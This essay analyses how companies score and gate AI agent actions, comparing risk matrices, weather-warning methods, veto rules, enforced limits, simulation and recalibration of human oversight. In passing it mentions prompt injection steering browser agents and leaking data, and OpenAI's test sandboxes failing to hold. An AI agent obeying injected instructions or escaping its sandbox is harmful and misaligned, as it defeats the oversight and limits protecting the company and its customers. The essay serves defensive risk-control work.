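Suppose that 200 payments and ten renewals are waiting one morning, and the only reviewer has eight hours. Reading everything would take more than 38 hours, so she approves whatever she can't get to. All 210 requests score 12, so the scores don't help her decide which to read first. If she takes them in random order, she gets through about a fifth and prevents about $2,200 of losses. If she reads the renewals first and then as many payments as she can, she prevents about $6,800. The tie is harmless when she can review everything above the threshold, but here it means she prevents only a third of the losses she could have.

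The migration has the largest expected loss, but reviewing it is the worst use of her time because the mistake usually isn't visible in the script. Approval would cost $60 and save $50. The backup from the earlier example would reduce the expected loss from $1,000 to about $54, so an hour spent making sure it exists would do far more good than an hour spent approving the migration.

The third question in the Dayos scheme is useful here. Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, calls it the "feasibility of human oversight". If nobody can judge an action, the company gains little by asking somebody to approve it. It should look for another control or keep the agent away from the task, as Dayos does in its strictest tier. None of the other published grids includes this question for each action.

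A company can measure how good its reviewers are. In its advice on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, IMDA tells organisations to test before deployment that human oversight works as intended, for example by attempting forbidden actions. A company could go further by slipping known mistakes into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could then calculate the threshold from the share caught for each kind of action.

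### How weather services sort and score warnings

Weather forecasters have a similar problem. A warning interrupts people, as an approval request does, and a service that issues too many loses their trust. More than a decade ago, the UK Met Office began to set its warning levels with a matrix of impact and likelihood, and several other countries followed. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology point out that in some of these schemes the warning level can fall when a hazard becomes more likely. Vague categories can also lead two forecasters with identical assessments to issue different warnings. They propose a method that avoids both problems, using heavy rain in Sydney over 24 hours as their example.

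1. Define severity categories that contain one another. "Moderate or worse" means more than 100 mm, "severe or worse" more than 150 mm, and "extreme" more than 200 mm. A day with 220 mm of rain counts in all three.
2. Rate the likelihood of every category. Below 10% is "unlikely", 10% to 40% is "possible", 40% to 70% is "likely", and anything higher is "very likely".
3. Look up the warning level for each of the three cells.
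4. Issue the highest of the three levels.

In the example, the forecaster sees a 66% chance of more than 100 mm, which counts as "likely", and rates the other two categories "possible". The highest level among these cells is orange, so the service issues an orange warning.

The warning level must also never fall when severity or likelihood rises, and the bottom row must never trigger a warning. The published Met Office matrix has yellow cells in its bottom row. Taken literally, these would mean a permanent warning, because there is always some small chance of severe weather.

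The overlapping categories prevent a lower-risk forecast from triggering a warning when a higher-risk one does not. Suppose the categories were separate and a warning required a 10% chance in at least one of them. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would trigger no warning, even though it has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would trigger one.

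The probability cut-offs come from what mistakes cost:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Taggart and Wilke illustrate this with an imaginary town on a river. At 3 metres the water covers a low causeway. The residents consider a missed flood about as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is 50%. At 4 metres the school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is 25%. At 6 metres a levee breaks, and a miss is four times as bad as one, so the cut-off is 20%.

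The same cut-offs can also be used to score the warnings later. If the cut-off is p, the penalty is p points for a false alarm, 1 − p for a miss and zero for a correct call. At the 6-metre line, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. A forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is q expects a penalty of (1 − q) × p for forecasting a chance above the cut-off and q × (1 − p) for forecasting one below it. The first penalty is smaller exactly when q is greater than p, so nobody can expect a better score by exaggerating or playing down the risk. The total score adds up these penalties over the cut-offs, with larger weights on the decisions that matter more. For the river town, the weights are 1, 3 and 10.

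On the Sydney day, 136 mm fell. With equal weights, the forecaster loses 0.3 points for not rating moderate rain "very likely" and 0.1 for each of the two higher categories, for a total of 0.5. Taggart and Wilke also simulated six forecasters. Those with better information scored better than those with worse, and those who followed the rules scored better than those who over-warned or under-warned.

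### What an agent version would need

To copy this method, a company would first need overlapping loss categories, such as over $1,000, over $10,000, over $100,000 and over $1 million, and a probability for each. This would settle the earlier disagreement between the three assessors who rated a bad contract renewal by its typical, average and worst loss, because they would all record the chance of losing more than each amount.

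The company would also need cut-offs. With a review that costs $10 and catches half of failures, a needless review costs $10 and a missed one costs half of the loss, less the $10 saved. The formula becomes

cut-off = 10 ÷ (10 + 0.5 × loss − 10) = 20 ÷ loss

which is the $20 threshold in another form. For losses over $1,000 the cut-off is 2%, and it falls by a factor of ten with each category, to 0.002% for losses over $1 million. The migration, with a 0.02% chance of losing more than $1 million, is ten times over the line and would go to a human. So would the renewal. The payment, with a 2% chance of losing more than $1,000, would just qualify, because a probability exactly on a cut-off counts as above it.

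But taking the highest level can understate the risk, because the method never adds the categories together. Suppose an action has a 1.9% chance of losing more than $1,000, a 0.19% chance of losing more than $10,000 and a 0.019% chance of losing more than $100,000. Each chance is just under its cut-off, so the agent acts alone, even though the expected loss is at least $53, more than twice the threshold.

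The scores would be most useful for frequent actions. For $2,000 payments, the exact cut-off is 1%, so the penalty is 0.01 points for a needless review and 0.99 for a missed failure. If four of a day's 200 payments are wrong, the score depends on what the company does.

| Policy | Needless reviews | Failures not sent for review | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every payment | 196 | 0 | 1.96 |
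| Review none | 0 | 4 | 3.96 |
| Review 50 suspicious payments, including three of the wrong ones | 47 | 1 | 1.46 |

In this case one point is worth $1,000, so reviewing every payment saves $2,000 a day compared with reviewing none, and reviewing only the suspicious ones saves another $500. The company could also use the score to compare two ways of rating payments, or to check whether a new model's ratings are better than the old one's.

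Scoring also requires knowing the outcomes. A weather service measures the rain whether or not it issued a warning, but a company would have to audit a sample of unsupervised actions and later check some that reviewers approved, because reviewers miss failures too. The weekly migrations fail so rarely that the company would learn almost nothing from the score.

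## Repairs and replacements

The cheapest repair to the example grid is to add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them. Adding works here because the bands are a factor of ten apart, which makes each band number a rounded logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log₁₀(expected loss) = log₁₀(probability) + log₁₀(loss)

A loss of $2,000 has a logarithm of 3.3, which rounds down to band 3. A probability of 2% has a logarithm of −1.7, which rounds down to −2, and the grid adds 6 to make it band 4. Adding the two bands and subtracting 6 therefore gives the logarithm of the expected loss, though rounding can make the result up to 2 too low.

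| Action | Expected loss | Bands multiplied | Bands added | Added, with the top loss band split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | $40 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Contract renewal | $810 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Database migration | $1,000 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

Adding the severity and likelihood scores instead of multiplying them turns the rank reversal into a three-way tie. The migration still scores too low because the open-ended top band gives a $5 million loss the same severity score as a $100,000 loss. If the designer splits that band at $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, the migration moves to band 6 and scores 8, ahead of the other two.

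The payment and the renewal still tie, because each sum covers a hundredfold range of expected losses. The ranges of neighbouring sums also overlap, so an action with a lower expected loss can score higher. For example, an action with a 1.1% chance of losing $11,000 has an expected loss of $121 and scores 8, while the renewal has an expected loss of $810 and scores 7. But the expected losses in such a reversal can't differ by more than a factor of ten, and scores that differ by two or more are always in the right order, as long as neither action is in an open-ended band.

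Krisper considers adding ranks no better founded than multiplying them, which is true of ranks in general. He also warns against combining an evenly spaced scale with a logarithmic one, because one step then means a little more risk on the first and ten times as much on the second. Adding works only if the bands are defined in probabilities and money, with the same ratio between neighbouring bands on both axes. The Cloud Security Alliance's ratings of autonomy and permission have no such bands, so adding them would not solve the problem.

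The split also raises the score for rare catastrophes. A 0.009% chance of losing $500 million now scores 1 + 8 = 9 instead of 5. If the company requires approval for scores of 7 and above, which roughly fits the $20 review threshold, a human reviews the action before the agent takes it. But a human must also review every action that could conceivably lose over $1 million, because the "under 0.01%" band has no lower limit. The designer can add lower likelihood bands, but supporting a rate under 0.001% takes about 300,000 clean runs, so those bands would rest on judgment.

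### Criteria that people can check

Changing the scoring formula doesn't help two assessors who disagree about whether a failure is "possible". *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) breaks likelihood and impact down into 64 factors that an assessor can document or verify. The assessor finds out whether anyone has tested the system for bias, how varied the affected people are, and how many incidents the organisation has recorded, instead of estimating how likely a biased decision is.

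As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each factor that applies. For a data leak, three impact factors might apply (many users, very sensitive data, very valuable data), which gives a 4. After an incident, a reviewer can check whether the assessor was right about each factor, which isn't possible when only the final rating is recorded.

Some of the disagreement only moves down a level, because someone must still decide how many users count as "many". Counting also treats the factors as equal. Four minor conditions give a 5, while a single condition that could bankrupt the company gives a 2, unless the assessor overrides the count, as Murphy and Matthews allow. They suggest combining the ratings, all from 1 to 5, like this:

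risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

This formula multiplies ranks, so the reversals remain. It also scores any risk 0 if its controls rate a 5. An agent with the worst likelihood and impact but top-rated controls would score 0, below one with the lowest likelihood and impact and poor controls, which would score 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams that use AI agents, has fewer and more precise questions. It sorts actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete), and a manager sets the agent's autonomy separately for each class in each workflow. When it is hard to tell whether an action is a write or a delete, the test is whether the agent could undo every change by itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has.

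- Cutting a suspicious laptop off the network is a write, because the agent can reconnect it.
- Stopping a running program is a delete, because the contents of its memory are gone even if the program restarts.
- Moving a file into quarantine is a delete, because getting it back depends on a saved copy that expires.

Under this test, the database migration is a delete even if the company has a backup. This avoids calling the migration "reversible" when the backup works 95% of the time. But the classes leave out size, so paying $5 and paying $5 million are both "spend". A manager has to add a limit on money or quantity to each permission.

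### Veto rules

A veto rule can depend on just one such answer. If every action that could destroy more than $1 million goes to a human, so does the migration, however unlikely the loss is. Like ARC's rule, a veto rule is valid on an ordinal scale. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* applies the same logic to mixed actions. If the agent may change a record alone but needs approval to email a customer, an action that does both needs approval.

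Other veto rules depend on a combination of properties. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents*, an article from an organisation that promotes measuring risk in money, recommends Meta's Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrustworthy material, it can reach sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three needs human approval or some other reliable check, because instructions hidden in the material it reads could make it send sensitive data to an attacker.

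The rule is quick to apply but covers only attacks. The migration agent accesses and changes sensitive data but reads nothing from outside, so it has only two of the properties and passes, even though it could destroy $5 million of records by mistake.

A company can also split an agent to satisfy the rule, so that one session reads the web and a fresh one sends the email. The FAIR Institute thinks this stops the attack, but the attacker's instructions could still reach the second session if the first passes on free text. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured data instead, which removes much of that risk.

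The drawback of veto rules is a crowded top tier, as with ARC. "Irreversible" is an especially broad criterion. IMDA gives payments as an example, so a company that took it literally would have someone approve all 200 payments a day.

The Chinese technology company Tencent reduces the number of approval requests from its coding agent, CodeBuddy, by letting approvals last. CodeBuddy reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can last for a whole project. If a permitted command later includes a suspicious addition, CodeBuddy can ask again, but this safeguard depends on software recognising the addition as suspicious.

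A veto also doesn't make the reviewer better at catching mistakes. Where a reviewer would miss most of them, as with the migration, the rule should require a rehearsal or a tested backup instead of the reviewer's approval.

### Limits that the agent can't exceed

Technical limits on an agent reduce the size of the possible loss, which approval requirements leave unchanged. IMDA calls this approach bounding risks through design. It tells organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, fix the steps of routine procedures, and run risky work in closed environments.

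Suppose the company's payment software refuses any payment by the agent over $1,000. The loss on one payment can no longer exceed band 2, so the score falls from 4 × 3 = 12 to 4 × 2 = 8, and an audit replaces the approval. Nobody has to estimate the severity, because the software caps the loss. But 200 payments of $1,000 in a day would still total $200,000, which is in the top band, so the company also needs a daily limit.

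Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, limits the total its payroll agent can transfer. Each month, before the agent starts, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates and expense limits apply, and the most it may transfer, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing that data.

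Limits on data work the same way. The FAIR Institute puts the cost of a breach at $150 per personal record, so a breach through an agent that can reach 500,000 records could cost $75 million, while one through an agent that can reach 600 could cost at most $90,000. A limit can easily sound tighter than it is. The institute suggests that restricting a marketing agent to active customers in North America would cap the damage at $200,000, but at $150 each that covers only about 1,300 people.

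The main drawback of a limit is that it stops the agent from doing some legitimate work. If 30 of the 200 daily invoices exceed $1,000, a person must handle them, which takes five hours a day at ten minutes each. Reviewing all 200 would take 33 hours. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, made a similar trade-off when its programmers tired of approving each step their coding assistants took. It let the programmers choose closed environments in which the assistants can run some commands without asking.

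IMDA prefers limits enforced in software to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may not follow. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a web browser, malicious text from a chatbot sometimes caused the agent to open whatever address the text named. A list of permitted sites would have blocked those visits.

A severity rating that relies on a limit, such as a sandbox, is accurate only while the limit holds, and the sandboxes in OpenAI's tests did not hold. The rating should therefore include the chance that the limit fails. IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

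### Calculating with ranges

Krisper would replace the grid with a simulation. The assessor writes down a plausible range for each quantity, such as a failure rate between 0.02% and 0.5%. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a loss-exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any chosen amount. Managers compare the curve with the losses they are willing to risk.

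Suppose the company runs one migration a week for a year. A failure costs $20,000 if the backup works and $5 million if it doesn't, and the backup fails 5% of the time. The migration's failure rate is as likely to be between 0.02% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 0.5%. The table gives two points on the curve, with limits the company might set.

| Loss in one year | Chance if the failure rate is 0.02% | Chance if it is 0.5% | Average over the range | Company's limit |
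|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10,000 | 1.0% | 23% | 7.3% | 10% |
| More than $1 million | 0.05% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

On average the migrations stay within both limits, but at the top of the range they exceed both. The example grid would have hidden this by making the assessor choose between bands 2 and 3. The calculation also helps the company decide what to do. If it tested its backup until the backup failed only 1% of the time, the chance of losing more than $1 million would be at most 0.3%.

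This approach removes the ties and reversals that bands cause, and it keeps the assessor's uncertainty visible. Krisper concedes that it doesn't solve everything. The assessor can still leave out a cause of failure. A curve for OpenAI's security tests that omitted escapes from the sandbox, for example, would have looked reassuring. It may also take years to learn whether an estimate of a rare loss was any good, and the company still has to choose its own limits.

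The best-known method of this kind in computer security is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues consider the most mature attempt to bring an insurer's style of calculation to cyber risk. FAIR multiplies the frequency of a loss by its size, using a range for each. The FAIR Institute applies it to an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day for security weaknesses and emails them the results. The institute assumes that 0.5% of the checks go wrong and produce a message that reads like a legal threat, and that each such message costs $50,000 to $250,000.

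| How often a bad message goes out | Annual loss at $50,000 to $250,000 each |
|---|---|
| 2.5 a week, as the FAIR Institute has it | $6.5 million to $32.5 million |
| 2.5 per working day, which is 0.5% of 500 | $31 million to $156 million |
| The FAIR Institute's stated total | $6 million to $12 million |

The institute confused days with weeks, and its total is wrong in either unit. Its main recommendation, that a person should send the emails, still holds because it would be right at any of these figures. The rest of the article is less well supported. The institute claims that $80,000 of controls will cut the annual loss from $12 million to under $50,000. The controls would have to stop at least 99.6% of the bad messages to do that, and the institute gives no evidence that they would.

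The usual objection to quantification is that poorly known inputs produce a precise-looking answer. Jackson and colleagues, who study catastrophic risks from advanced AI, say the inputs are poor because public incident records suffer from selective reporting and experts struggle to estimate anything without data to calibrate on. Most models also assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. In the migration example, an agent that can delete the live database may also be able to delete the backup. The two failures would then tend to happen together, and the 5% would be far too low.

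Jackson and colleagues reply that building a model is useful before anyone trusts its numbers, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence, and people can update it as evidence arrives. Readers can ask where the figure in "the backup fails 5% of the time" came from, but a severity rating of 4 gives them nothing to question. The matrix also depends on the same poor inputs as the model. A range can show that a better estimate isn't needed. If reviewing a $2,000 payment saves more than it costs at any failure rate above 1%, the company gains nothing by finding out whether the rate is 2% or 4%.

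The reply is good for people who see the whole calculation but weaker for a board that sees only "$50,000", which is how the FAIR Institute suggests presenting the result. Giving the board the range and the two or three most important assumptions would help.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a quantitative method from nuclear engineering to general-purpose AI systems. Nuclear engineers use the method to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core by tracing each sequence of events that could cause it. For AI, assessors trace the paths from what a system can do to the harm it could cause. Because the system's parts have no known failure rates to combine, assessors then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, as in a risk matrix, but they also document the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

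### Correcting ratings from the agent's record

All of these methods start from estimates that a company can later correct. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, every permission has an owner, an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the decision to grant it, such as a significant change of model. If nobody renews a permission in time, the agent needs approval for each action it used to take alone. These rules might have led OpenAI to reconsider its tests after agents reached the internet in May.

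The guide's sample entries let an agent gain autonomy through good performance. In one, an agent disconnects infected computers, and at first an analyst approves each case. After making accurate decisions for a quarter, the agent may disconnect up to five workstations per incident on its own when confidence in the detection is high. After two false alarms in a quarter, it stays under supervision or returns to it.

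A clean quarter can be weak evidence, because it measures time instead of the number of decisions. Suppose the agent handles 30 cases a quarter and is wrong in 2% of them. The chance of a clean quarter is

0.98³⁰ = 55%

and the chance of at least one clean quarter in a year is 96%. If each quarter is a fresh attempt, an agent with that error rate will almost certainly earn its promotion. A rule that required 300 correct decisions in a row would pass the same agent only 0.2% of the time on a given attempt, though at 30 cases a quarter each attempt could take two and a half years.

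IMDA treats a low rate of approvers overruling the agent as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Approvers would also rarely overrule a reliable agent, so the company needs another check, such as planted mistakes, to tell the two apart. IMDA also suggests matching the review to the change. A reworded prompt might need a light check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full review.

Recalibration costs staff time and good logs, and it helps far more with the daily payments than with the weekly migration.

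### Which remedies have evidence from agents

Enforced limits have the most direct evidence. IMDA describes a test of an agent that answers staff questions at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Testers from the consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights. They steered conversations towards data that an account shouldn't reach, then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. IMDA doesn't report how often data leaked. In the Hugging Face breach, a limit failed.

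The evidence for the other remedies is weaker. Terminal 3 and Tencent use theirs in working products, but IMDA gives no error rates for either. Murphy and Matthews say their factors still need testing in real organisations. The sample entries in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* are invented, and the FAIR Institute's cases are illustrations.

| Flaw | Added logarithmic bands | Checkable criteria | Veto rules | Enforced limits | Ranges and simulation | Recalibration |
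|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks tie | Reduce it | No effect | Worsen it in the top tier | Help in the top loss band | Remove it | No effect |
| A small change crosses a line | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduce it; a limit remains | No effect |
| Smaller risks outrank larger ones | Reduce it to a factor of ten | No effect | Prevent it for extreme losses | No effect | Remove it if the inputs are right | No effect |
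| Raters disagree | No effect | Reduce it | Reduce it if the criterion is checkable | Reduce it for severity | Make it visible | Reduces it for frequent actions |
| Nobody knows the failure rate | No effect | Replace it with a count of conditions | Make it matter less | Make it matter less | Make it visible | Solves it for frequent actions |
| The top loss band has no ceiling | Reduce it; losses over $100 million still share one band | No effect | Make it matter less | Remove it while the limit holds | Reduce it; the largest losses stay uncertain | No effect |
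| Rare catastrophes go unchecked | Reduce it | No effect | Send them to a human, who may miss the mistake | Cap the loss while the limit holds | Reduce it if the assessor thinks of them | No effect |
| Evidence from agents | Worked example only | None from its designers | In use, no error rates | Tests, and one major failure | Illustrative cases | Invented samples |
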